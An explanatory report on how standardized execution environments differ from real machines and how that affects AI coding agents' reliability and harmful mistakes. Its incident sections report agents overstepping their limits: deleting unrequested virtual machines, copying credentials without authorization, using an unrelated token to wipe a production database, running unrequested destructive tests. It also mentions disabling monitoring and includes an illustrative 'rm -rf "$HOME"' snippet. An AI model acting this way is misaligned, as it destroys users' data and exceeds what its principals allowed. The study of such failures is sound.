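# Standardized execution environments and the reliability of AI agents

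## What is a standardized execution environment, and how does it differ from a real machine?

An AI agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps, running commands or calling tools to do work such as writing software, processing data and administering computers. Its execution environment is everything its actions touch: the operating system, the shell (the program that interprets typed commands), files, installed software, credentials, network and computing resources. A standardized environment starts every run from the same known snapshot, whereas a real machine is a computer in ordinary use, with its own configuration, history and valuable data.

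Researchers mostly test agents in standardized environments, but many users run them on real machines, where some agents have deleted data the machines' owners needed. Would confining agents to standardized environments reduce such mistakes, and what drawbacks would that have? Does an agent that behaves safely in a clean test environment also behave safely on somebody's laptop?

### One task, step by step

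A language model only produces text. The harness, which is the software around the model, gives it tools, runs its commands and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) follows a small job through the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the text file that introduces the project. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the files and network that commands may access, a short note giving the machine's current folder and shell, and finally the user's request. In Bolin's example, the folder is under `/Users` and the shell is zsh, the usual combination on a Mac.

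The model responds with a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command on the machine, appends the output to the prompt and sends the prompt back to the model. The model can then request another command, such as one that edits the file. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user, in this case reporting that the diagram is in place.

The model therefore gets information about the machine only through this text. If the opening prompt leaves something out, the model has to rely on the output of commands the agent happens to run, or on habits from its training. An agent that never checks which version of a program it is using has to guess when it writes its next command. Long tasks involve many such guesses. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks, and the average run took 239 rounds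 and 89 minutes.

### Images, containers and virtual machines

An image is a stored snapshot of a system from which anyone can start identical copies. It holds operating system files, programs, libraries and usually the code the agent will work on. A container is one or more processes started from an image, with their own view of the file system and limited access to the host computer. Docker's *What is a container?* explains that the image never changes. Containers started from the same image therefore begin with the same files, and each writes its changes to its own layer, which is deleted with the container.

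A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and boots its own kernel, the core of the operating system that controls the hardware. Containers share their host's kernel, so they start in about a second but are less isolated than virtual machines.

Agent benchmarks adopted images after less controlled setups gave inconsistent results. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, consists of 2,294 reported issues from 12 Python projects. An agent edits the project's code, and the fix counts as working if it passes the project's own tests. Evaluators at first used conda, which separates sets of Python packages but leaves the rest of the computer as it is. Results varied with the platform and each user's configuration, so a test could fail because of the computer even when the fix was correct. SWE-bench's *Containerized Evaluation Harness* (2024) gave every task its own Docker image, after which 2,289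 of the 2,294 reference solutions passed consistently.

The same recipe can produce different images. The research group Epoch AI noted that the SWE-bench recipes generally don't specify software versions, so a build downloads whatever is current that day. Epoch AI published finished images instead. According to *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the newest versions often break the setup. *SWE-Opt* (2026), which measures how well models speed up code, identifies each image by its digest, a fingerprint of the exact contents, and fixes the processor core and the memory limit. *EnvBench* (2025) tests automated methods of installing software and runs them in containers because they might otherwise corrupt the host.

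Fixed conditions make comparisons between models fair, but they also limit how far the results apply. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, draw an analogy with wind tunnels, where engineers can compare two wings because the airflow is the same for both, but the measurements are not guaranteed to hold for airflow that nobody tested. In machine learning, a distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system was trained or tested and those in which people use it. Moving an agent from a benchmark image to a real machine is a distribution shift, and its size depends on the machine.

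Writers for Epoch AI's newsletter judged that the environment usually has little effect on benchmark scores unless it is broken or lets the agent cheat. Changing the harness had a larger effect, moving GPT-5's result on a subset of SWE-bench by up to 11%. But their judgement concerns environments built for the benchmark, and may not apply to a computer that nobody prepared for the agent.

### What a real machine adds

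A benchmark image contains what the task needs and little else. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) turns real coding sessions into test tasks. Its instructions for building each image are to install what redoing the task plausibly needs, skip the rest, and make sure the tests run without a network. What gets skipped includes much of what makes one person's computer different from another's. The table gives examples.

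| Difference | What a real machine may have | How a routine command can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system and shell dialect | macOS or Windows where the image has Linux; zsh or PowerShell where it has bash | `sed -i` edits a file in place on Linux. The macOS version expects an extra argument, so the same line usually fails. |
| Links and paths | Folder names with spaces; symbolic links, which point to another location | In bash, `rm -rf /home/ann/old work` without quotation marks deletes `/home/ann/old` and a separate item, `work`. |
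| Environment variables (named settings that programs read) | Values that the owner set long ago | `rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"` deletes whatever folder the variable happens to name. |
| Software versions | Several versions of one program side by side | `python` starts a version without the project's libraries. |
| Leftover files | Drafts and experiments outside version control | `git clean -fd` removes files that git does not track. A fresh copy of a project has none; on a laptop they may be the only copies. |
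| Credentials | Saved logins and cloud keys | A command that would stop for lack of permission in an image succeeds against a live account. |
| Other running programs | Databases, editors, long computations | `pkill python` ends the owner's overnight job along with the agent's test. |
| The owner's data | Mail, photographs, business records | Any of these slips can destroy something that exists nowhere else. |

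Some of these errors are easier to detect than others. The failed `sed` command returns a message that the agent can read and use to correct the command on its next step. The unquoted deletion succeeds, and its output may not show that it removed the wrong folder.

Differences between environments can also combine to cause failures. While shrinking the SWE-bench images, an engineer at Epoch AI set the environment variable `PIP_NO_CACHE_DIR` to 1 to stop pip, Python's package installer, from storing downloads. Some images then failed to build. Versions of pip before 19 crash on that value, and the oldest tasks used pip 10, although the base image shared by all the tasks came with a much newer version. Setting the variable to 0 worked everywhere, although it looks like the opposite instruction. The problem took an experienced person a day to sort out, even though specialists had built the collection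 of images to be orderly.

### The same problem with human operators

Software engineers faced this problem long before it affected agents. In *Configuration Drift*, Morris (2012) described how servers that start out alike grow more and more different through manual changes, updates and "general entropy". In *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (2013), the developer Chad Fowler gave examples such as unrecorded quick edits from a late-night outage, and critical scheduled jobs in unexpected places that only one person knew about. Developers' computers also differed from the ones that ran their software for customers. A developer might work on a Mac with the small database SQLite while the live service used Linux and MySQL. *Dev/prod parity*, part of the Twelve-Factor App's recommendations for web software, warned that tiny incompatibilities between such setups make code that passed its tests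 fail in production, and advised using the same type and version of each supporting service everywhere.

Engineers tried two remedies for drift. Tools such as Puppet and Chef reapply a written configuration at intervals, but they correct only the parts of a machine that someone has described in that configuration. *Phoenix Server* (2012) therefore recommended regularly destroying servers and rebuilding them from scratch. *Immutable Server* (2013) recommended never modifying a running server, and instead changing the base image, testing it and replacing the old machine. By 2017 this was the ordinary way to operate containers, as described in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017). The case for replacement rested more on working experience than on measurement. Data often has to outlast the server, so operators keep it in databases and storage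 outside the container. The container then needs access to them, which matters for agents.

### Four properties in one word

The word "standardized" covers several properties that do not have to occur together. One is uniformity, which means that the environment is the same from run to run. A factory could connect forty identical control terminals, all running an obscure operating system, to its live production line. An agent would find the same conditions at every terminal, but they would be unlike anything in its training, and a wrong command would reach real equipment with no way to undo it. Another property is familiarity, which means that the environment resembles those in which the model was trained. An ordinary Linux server with bash, Python and git may be very familiar to a model and still carry eight years of undocumented changes, hold the credentials for a customer database and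 have no backup.

Isolation means that the agent cannot reach anything of value outside the environment. An old laboratory computer with no network connection is isolated, even if its software is unusual. Isolation does not protect data inside the environment, such as the only copy of a year's measurements on that computer's disk. The last property, disposability, means that the owner can discard the environment and restore it with little effort. Someone who saves a nightly snapshot of an unusual, constantly changing virtual machine has disposability without the other three properties. Restoring the snapshot brings back the files but does not undo an email that the agent sent that afternoon.

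Containers are almost automatically uniform and disposable. How familiar they are to the model depends on how the developer trained it, and how isolated they are depends on what the operator connects to them. Knowing that an agent runs in a container is therefore not enough to judge what it can damage. If a user makes a home folder available inside a container, for example, deleting files there deletes the originals. A sandbox is an environment that enforces isolation through technical limits on files, network or permissions, but its coverage can also be partial. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies to the agent's own shell tool, while tools from other suppliers must enforce their own guardrails.

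### Harmful mistakes and expected harm

A harmful mistake is an action nobody asked for that destroys, exposes or wrongly changes something of value. Failing the task does not count by itself, so an agent that leaves a bug in place has not made a harmful mistake. An agent that fixes the bug but wipes the owner's unsaved work has made one, even though it passes the tests. Benchmark scores can miss this damage because a grader that checks only the requested outputs won't detect losses elsewhere, and a fresh image contains little of value that an agent could damage.

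The expected harm of a run is the probability of a harmful mistake multiplied by its average severity:

expected harm per run = *p* × *S*

The expected total harm over *N* runs is *N* × *p* × *S*. Suppose a company runs an agent 10,000 times, and in 20 of those runs the agent deletes something it should have kept, at an average cost of $5,000. In this invented example, *p* is 0.002 and *S* is $5,000, so the expected harm is $10 per run and the total loss is $100,000. If a more familiar environment halved the number of bad deletions to 10, the loss would fall to $50,000. If the agent instead made all 20 bad deletions in a disposable copy, where each one costs only a $50 rerun, the loss would fall to $1,000. To save as much by reducing frequency alone, the company would have to eliminate 99% of the bad deletions.

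Uniformity and familiarity should mainly affect *p*, and isolation and disposability should mainly affect *S*. The division is not strict, since an agent without credentials for a live database cannot delete it. Some jobs also cannot be easily rerun, because an agent that has to tidy a real mailbox must be able to change it.

The average can also hide the losses that matter most. In the invented example, the $100,000 total could also come from 19 deletions at $1,000 each and one at $81,000. Preventing half of the deletions at random would then leave a 50% chance that the $81,000 deletion still happens.

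## What kinds of harmful mistakes do agents make on real machines?

Most of the harmful mistakes that users have publicized are deletions. In some, the agent misread the state of the computer or ran a shell command that didn't do what it intended. In others, it had correct information about the computer but went beyond what the user had asked for. A more standard environment might prevent misreadings, but it would do less to keep an agent within its instructions.

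### Deleting the home folder

On 10 July 2026, the day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the investor Matt Shumer was using the flagship version, Sol, in Codex for a clean-up task on a Mac. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job) got the value of `$HOME` wrong and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. That command deletes Shumer's home folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Shumer stopped the process, but most of the files were already gone.

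Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, said on 16 July that OpenAI had looked into "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said they happened most often when users had given Codex full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automatic review of its actions. The model tried to redefine HOME as a temporary directory and then deleted the real home directory by mistake.

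HOME is an environment variable that holds the path of the user's home folder, where many programs keep their settings. Developers sometimes point it at an empty temporary folder to test a program without touching those settings, then delete the temporary folder. The following lines illustrate how this can go wrong and are not a log of Shumer's case.

```
# Illustration only

# Command 1: create a temporary home and run the tests there
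export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
./run_tests.sh

# Command 2: clean up
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

If one shell runs all of these lines, the last one deletes the temporary folder, as intended. But some harnesses start a new shell for each command. HOME then has its original value again when the last line runs, and that line deletes the owner's files. Putting everything on one line can fail too. In `HOME=/tmp/review rm -rf "$HOME"`, the shell fills in `$HOME` before the new value takes effect, so `rm` receives the old path. OpenAI's explanation is consistent with either error.

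The mistake on Shumer's Mac could happen on an ordinary machine, because the HOME variable works the same way on a Mac, on a Linux server and in a container. An agent could also make it in a benchmark image without anyone noticing.

A simpler mistake erased most of another user's Mac in December 2025. Willison (2025) quoted the command that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had run: `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The shell replaces `~/` with the path of the home folder, so the command applied to three project folders and the user's entire home folder. The user had asked for help cleaning up an old code repository, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. Deleting files was part of the task, as it probably was in Shumer's case, but the agent targeted the wrong files. A rule against deleting anything would have prevented both the damage and the clean-up.

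In a third case, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it while trying to undo an error, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

### Links, shells and drives on Windows

Some deletions did depend on features of the machine that a typical Linux image lacks. In September 2026 a developer had Claude Code repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. Most of the work went well, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. But when the agent rebuilt a testing environment that involved junctions (Windows links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another), it treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted what it found there.

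TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports the loss of 48,218 files in 103 seconds. That is about 470 files a second, too fast for someone watching the screen to save much. The agent also damaged the project's git repository so badly that the developer could not recover the file history. Git normally keeps that history inside the project folder, so losing the folder means losing the history too, unless there is a copy elsewhere. The only source for this account is a Reddit post that is no longer online.

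On Linux, `rm -rf` normally removes a symbolic link and leaves the folder it points to alone. On Windows, some ways of deleting folders follow a junction and delete the contents of the folder it points to. This is the clearest case in which familiarity might have mattered, since an agent that had only worked in Linux images would have had no experience with junctions. But it is only a guess that Claude Code was applying a Linux habit.

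*Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes another incident on Windows. On 4 August 2026, a user asked Codex to audit the files that record its earlier sessions. One file contained Codex's own safety instructions, which included a destructive command. Bash, the usual Linux shell, ran that text as code and deleted the user's home directory. Text can become a command in several ways. For example, bash runs any text between two backticks, even inside double quotation marks. PowerShell, the standard Windows shell, uses the backtick to mark special characters, so a line that is harmless in one shell can be dangerous in the other.

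How a user has arranged their disk may also matter. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that Codex, running GPT-5.4, had wiped about 240 GB from the Downloads folder and elsewhere. The user had earlier moved the standard Windows folders from the C drive to the D drive to save space, and had asked the agent to move a downloaded project to D too. A fresh Windows image would not have had these relocated folders, but the report does not establish that they caused the deletion.

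### A safety test on real files

*Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) describes a loss in August 2026 that began when the developer tried to stop agents on Guillemot's machine from filling `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, with gigabytes of leftovers. Guillemot asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to give each agent a part of `/tmp` that would empty itself over time. An agent left open for a week might lose files it was still using, so Fable wrote a script to detect running agents. Guillemot found the script too complicated. Fable then started an unrequested critical review of its own design.

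The review twice triggered Anthropic's safety classifier, a program that screens conversations for dangerous content. Each time, the system switched to a less capable model, first Claude Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 noticed that a symbolic link inside `/tmp` could cause files outside it to be deleted. It wrote a deletion script that was meant to reject any target outside `/tmp`, and tested the script by telling it to delete the home folder. The script instead erased everything except `/tmp`, which mostly contained the junk that Guillemot had wanted to remove.

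Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the failure to a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use the same name for different things. It also suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed, but nobody has repeated the task with Fable to check. Guillemot recovered part of the data. Many files were on GitHub, and Codex pieced together others from fragments that survived in places such as session logs.

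Opus 4.8 was right to be concerned about links, and its misreading of the machine mattered less than its harmful decision to test the script on the only home folder. The script contained a bug, which is common in new code and is the reason for testing it. A dummy folder would have exposed the same bug. In a disposable container, even the reckless test would have produced a useful result, and recovery would have taken only a restart.

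### Going beyond the request

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the models, describes a case from the company's own offices. A user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. The agent looked for them in one namespace, a group of names that a system searches together, and did not find them. Without asking, it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It stopped their running processes and forcibly removed worktrees, separate working copies of a code project. The agent later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone, and it stopped after the user objected.

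The search result was correct, but it only showed that the three names were not in that namespace. An agent could reasonably have searched elsewhere or asked the user. OpenAI attributes such behaviour to the model being too eager to finish the task and assuming that an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. Sol behaved this way more often than its predecessor GPT-5.5, as OpenAI's simulations before release had also indicated, although the absolute rate stayed low.

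In a second example from the system card, a job on a remote computer could not read its files in cloud storage. Sol searched hidden folders on the local machine for saved logins, copied an access token and two cache files to the remote computer, and restarted the job. The user had asked Sol to keep the job running but had not authorized it to move credentials between machines. Nothing was lost, but the remote computer now held a copy of the token.

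OpenAI also tested for a narrower kind of accidental data destruction. The testers added a user's changes and data to the task environment and checked whether the model could finish its work without overwriting them. Sol was slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but the two were equally good on a combined measure of finishing the task and avoiding overwrites. A good score on this test does not rule out other mistakes, such as deleting the wrong virtual machine.

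An agent did much more damage with a credential it found in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depended on, in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the database with a single request to Railway, which hosted the data.

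A summary on bubbles.town sets out the steps:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the service where developers try out changes.
2. It ran into credentials that did not match, and set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of storage.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. PocketOS had created that token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway's system also accepted it for deleting production volumes.
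5. Railway asked for no confirmation. It kept the volume's backups in the same volume, so the agent deleted those too.

The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS eventually recovered the data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details because some of them come from the agent's own explanation. Crane called that explanation a confession, but it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a model writing about its past actions produces plausible text from the record in front of it. The explanation isn't needed to establish that the deletion happened or what the token allowed.

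In two other reports, an agent also did more than it was asked to do. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database in July 2026 when GPT-5.6 Sol ran "destructive integration tests" that nobody had requested. Later that year, the GitHub user lasertiger complained about a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*. Systemd is the program that starts and supervises the other services on most Linux computers. The user put the cost at more than $10,000. The server ran Linux on Amazon's cloud, one of the most ordinary setups an agent is likely to run on.

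### Which properties would have helped?

The table lists whether each property, taken separately, would have prevented the loss or made it minor. These are judgements based on the published accounts, since nobody has rerun the incidents under other conditions.

| Incident | Uniformity | Familiarity | Isolation | Disposability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol deletes the home folder through HOME (July 2026) | No | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
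| Claude Code adds `~/` to a deletion (December 2025) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code follows Windows junctions (September 2026) | No | Probably | Yes, if the live files had been out of reach | Yes |
| Bash runs text from a Codex log (August 2026) | No | Possibly | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 tests a deletion script on the home folder (August 2026) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol deletes virtual machines 5, 6 and 7 (2026) | Possibly, by making the names easy to find | No | Yes, if it had access only to machines 1, 2 and 3 | Partly, since work after the last snapshot would be lost |
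| GPT-5.6 Sol copies credentials (2026) | Possibly, if the job had started with working access | No | Yes, if no other credentials had been within reach | No, since restoring a disk does not recall a copied token |
| Cursor deletes the PocketOS database (April 2026) | Possibly, if the staging credentials had matched | No | Yes, if the live token had been out of reach | Partly, since separate backups would have saved the data but not prevented an outage |

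Isolation would have helped in every row, almost by definition. But several of these users wanted work done on the real machine. Guillemot's agents were filling a real disk, and someone at OpenAI wanted three virtual machines deleted. An empty container would be useless for such jobs, so isolation has to mean narrower permissions, such as a credential that works only on those three machines.

Whether an agent can safely delete something depends on what the owner has saved elsewhere. Virtual machines are often easy to replace, but the ones at OpenAI held work that existed nowhere else. PocketOS had backups, but they were stored where they would be lost along with the original.

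A uniform image could reduce how often an agent oversteps its limits, but it would not make the agent more respectful of them. The PocketOS agent began searching for a token after it encountered mismatched credentials, and Sol chose other virtual machines after a search failed. An agent would run into fewer such obstacles if an operator's staging systems were identical and well maintained. But some obstacles, such as a mistyped name or an expired login, have nothing to do with the image, and an agent with the same habits would respond to them in the same way.

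Unfamiliarity with the machine is a strong explanation for the junction case and a weaker one for the session log case. It is hard to explain the HOME deletion this way, because that mistake involved one of the most familiar features of Unix systems. Training in a similar environment teaches a model to avoid an error only if the error has consequences there, and deleting an empty home folder in a throwaway container may have none.

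### Bug reports for three coding agents

Publicized deletions are few and unusual. Users' bug reports are a broader source. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied 3,864 bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They started with 6,051 bug reports that developers had closed on the tools' public GitHub pages by 12 December 2025, and removed duplicates, tests, reports about obsolete features and reports that did not describe a real defect. They built their categories from 200 reports per tool and sorted the rest by hand, reading the description, the discussion and any error logs.

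| Root cause | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Connections to other services and programs | 826 | 21.4% |
| Configuration and setup | 613 | 15.9% |
| User interface | 430 | 11.1% |
| Environment and platform compatibility | 404 | 10.5% |
| Behaviour of the AI model | 385 | 10.0% |
| Performance and resource limits | 313 | 8.1% |
| Building and running commands | 262 | 6.8% |
| Session state and context | 253 | 6.5% |
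| Handling of code and files | 218 | 5.6% |
| Permissions and security | 160 | 4.1% |

Configuration and environment together account for 1,017 bugs, or 26.3%. The share was 28.5% for Claude Code, 25.5% for Gemini CLI and 22.2% for Codex. Many of the causes resemble the differences between images and real machines: 132 bugs involved paths and directories, 127 involved environment variables, 118 came from differences between shells and 34 came from differences between file systems.

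The 26.3% is only a rough measure of the trouble that varied machines cause. It includes 64 bugs due to errors in documentation and 104 due to failed installations or updates, some of which could happen on any computer. But Zhang and colleagues excluded reports of problems caused by the user's own misuse or faulty configuration. An agent on a real machine, such as a badly configured laptop, might run into those problems too, so this exclusion probably lowers the figure.

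The table also does not show that the environment causes more errors than the model does. Most of these bugs are faults in the harness, such as a command that hangs or a setting the program ignores. Zhang and colleagues generally did not count a one-off wrong answer from the model as a bug, and they note that users seldom report such answers. The 10% for model behaviour therefore mostly reflects persistent problems that someone reported.

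Very few of the bugs were harmful mistakes in the sense used here. Zhang and colleagues classed 66 of them (1.7%) as security bugs, a category that includes unintended destructive actions, data exposure and unauthorized access. Most environment-related bugs presumably just stopped the tool from working, which is annoying but does little harm. The study supports the view that differences between machines are a common source of failure, but it does not estimate how often such failures destroy something.

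### What incident reports cannot show

Incident reports don't count the runs in which nothing went wrong, so they can't establish a failure rate. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without any attacker. To take two hypothetical totals, the rate would be about one in 5,300 over a million runs and one in 5.3 million over a billion. Cyera also sells products for controlling AI agents, which gives it an interest in finding many cases.

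Incident trackers group losses differently, so their counts differ. The AI Incident Database lists Shumer's lost files and Lemos's lost database as two incidents. The OECD's monitor covers several developers' losses in one entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, with an AI-generated summary of news coverage. Several articles about one social media post can make an event look better documented than it is.

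Comparisons between environments have the same weakness. Vaughan pointed out that every deletion reported in July happened in full access mode with no sandbox. Effective sandboxes would produce this pattern, but so could chance. If one in ten comparable runs took place in a sandbox and the sandbox had no effect, there would still be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that five reported deletions all came from runs without one. Deletions in sandboxes are also probably less likely to be reported, because a user who loses a disposable copy restores it and has little reason to tell anyone.

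The cause of a data loss can be hard to establish. In a later post in the forum thread about Windows deletions, a Mac user reported that the contents of a friend's Documents folder disappeared on 22 September 2026, the day they first used the Codex app. Codex was working in a sandbox that limited its changes to one subfolder, and it was set to ask for approval. The session log contained no command that would have deleted or moved the folder. The app may have caused the loss in some other way, or the timing may have been a coincidence. The case is worth including, but it is too early to count it as a sandbox failure.

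Public reports are also biased towards damage that people notice. Break-ins during cybersecurity tests have made the news, and an empty home folder is easy to notice, but a copied credential leaves no visible damage. OpenAI found its credential case because it monitors its own staff's agent sessions. Its examples of serious misbehaviour include disabling monitoring systems and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. On a private laptop, where nobody reads the agent's logs, such mistakes could go unreported as long as nothing visibly breaks.

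## How much does an agent's performance change when only the environment changes?

Giving the same model the same task twice and changing only the environment isolates the environment's effect, which incident reports cannot separate from the effects of the model, the task and the user. In the experiments so far, this effect ranges from almost nothing to the loss of more than a third of an agent's successes. Renaming fields in a tool's output hardly matters, while changing the screen layout or adding a queue of competing jobs matters a lot. Nearly all of these experiments measure task success, which is only loosely related to harmful mistakes.

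Scores also vary between runs of the same agent in the same environment. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, using three models and two harnesses. A score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they counted. If an experiment runs each task only once per environment, a drop of two or three points may be due to chance.

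### Renamed fields and failed calls

The broadest test of small changes comes from Princeton University. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files. In tau-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer, such as changing a booking, by reading and editing a database. The study used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each model attempted each task five times.

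They then ran the tasks under altered conditions and compared the accuracy with the original:

*R*<sub>fault</sub> = min(*Acc*<sub>fault</sub> / *Acc*<sub>0</sub>, 1)

*R*<sub>env</sub> = min(*Acc*<sub>pert</sub> / *Acc*<sub>0</sub>, 1)

*Acc*<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy in the original environment, *Acc*<sub>fault</sub> is the accuracy when some tool calls fail, and *Acc*<sub>pert</sub> is the accuracy after changes to the format of tools and data. The ratio of *Acc*<sub>pert</sub> to *Acc*<sub>0</sub>, capped at 1, is called environment robustness. A model that solves 80% of the tasks originally and 72% after the change scores 0.9. If it solves 84% after the change, it scores 1.

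In the fault test, each call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault, usually a timeout, server error, rate-limit error or network failure. Few of these faults reached the agents. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. The probability that a call visibly fails is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 2%. An agent that makes 20 calls has roughly a 35% chance of seeing at least one failure, and it can then retry the call itself.

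The format changes were mild too. A tau-bench tool that used to return `flight_number` and a departure time of `14:00:00` now returned `flightNumber` and `2:00 PM`, inside an extra layer of labels. The input names also changed, but the test software translated them back before the call reached the database. The agent could still get the same information, and every tool did the same job. On GAIA, the wording of the question changed as well, so that score reflects changes to both the environment and the instructions.

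Most models scored close to 1 on both measures. Rewording the instructions hurt performance more. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each request in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Some models coped well, but others lost a lot of accuracy, especially on GAIA. The researchers suggest that tau-bench gives an agent few possible actions, which limits the effect of a misreading, whereas on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different web search.

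These results suggest that agents don't break down whenever a detail of their surroundings is unfamiliar, but the tests covered few of the differences between an image and a real machine. Rabanser and colleagues say they did not test database migrations, new versions of a service or rearranged documents. They also did not test anything like the Windows junctions or relocated folders in the incidents described earlier.

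### Several jobs on one machine

A benchmark usually gives each task its own container, but on a real computer, a user may ask for a data-processing job while a software build is still running. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built AOS-Bench to measure how well agents handle overlapping tasks. In its heavy setting, 20 tasks arrive over 60 minutes on a machine with four processor cores and 8 GiB of memory, and the agent has four hours to finish them. For comparison, the same system also does each task alone on the machine.

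| Model and harness | Tasks run alone | Shared workload | Loss (points) | Shared ÷ alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 75.5% | 62.5% | 13.0 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 71.0% | 52.9% | 18.1 | 0.75 |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 60.1% | 44.4% | 15.7 | 0.74 |
| Kimi K3, Kimi Code | 65.3% | 46.0% | 19.3 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Code | 58.1% | 35.4% | 22.7 | 0.61 |

With ten lighter tasks, the losses ranged from 1.8 points for Claude Opus 5 to 25.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The two smallest losses could have been due to chance.

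These losses are far larger than those in the Princeton study, but they came mainly from tasks that agents never started, did not finish in time, or finished after the run had used more than its share of memory. Agents misunderstanding the machine accounted for less of the loss. The unstarted, late, and over-memory tasks account for 7.3 of the 13.0 points that Claude Opus 5 lost and nearly all the points that the other four systems lost. Tasks that an agent completed normally contributed at most 1.3 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro worked on one task at a time and never started 48% of them.

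In AOS-Bench, median processor use stayed below 30% while tasks waited, so the machine was not short of processing power. A fixed rule of running two tasks at once came within four points of the best policy that the agents managed themselves. The benchmark changes the job as well as the environment, because the agent has to manage a queue in addition to solving tasks. The result matters for companies that give an agent a stream of work, but it does not predict how an agent performs on a single task on a busy laptop.

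### Tools that change over time

Many agents also rely on outside services, such as a ticket search or a shared task list. Agents often connect to these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of describing tools to a model. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed 515 MCP servers through their published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

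To measure how server changes affect agents, researchers had a language model revise the code of 123 servers in five rounds. The revisions included adding tools, changing tool inputs and rewriting tool descriptions. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original and revised servers, and another model graded how well they completed each task on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4's score fell 13.7%, from 7.23 to 6.24, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell 14.4%, from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6 started at about the same score but lost only 5%.

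The weakest models' scores hardly changed. Llama 3.3 70B scored 3.84 and then 3.93, which would give it a perfect ratio of 1 even though it did badly both times. Environment robustness is therefore informative only alongside the original score.

One task shows why these changes were harsher than Princeton's. The user wants morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original tool accepted city names and returned every train between the two cities. The revised description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked them up, searched for trains between one station in each city, and missed trains that used other stations. Its score fell from a perfect 10 to 5. The new description made a worse plan look reasonable, whereas a field renamed from `flight_number` to `flightNumber` still has only one sensible reading.

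The errors across all tasks fit this explanation. For the three strongest models, planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%, while errors in choosing tools or writing valid calls did not increase significantly. Adding a tool lowered the score by 0.96 on average, and removing one lowered it by only 0.13. The models could still use the tools, but they planned less well when they had more options and new descriptions to consider.

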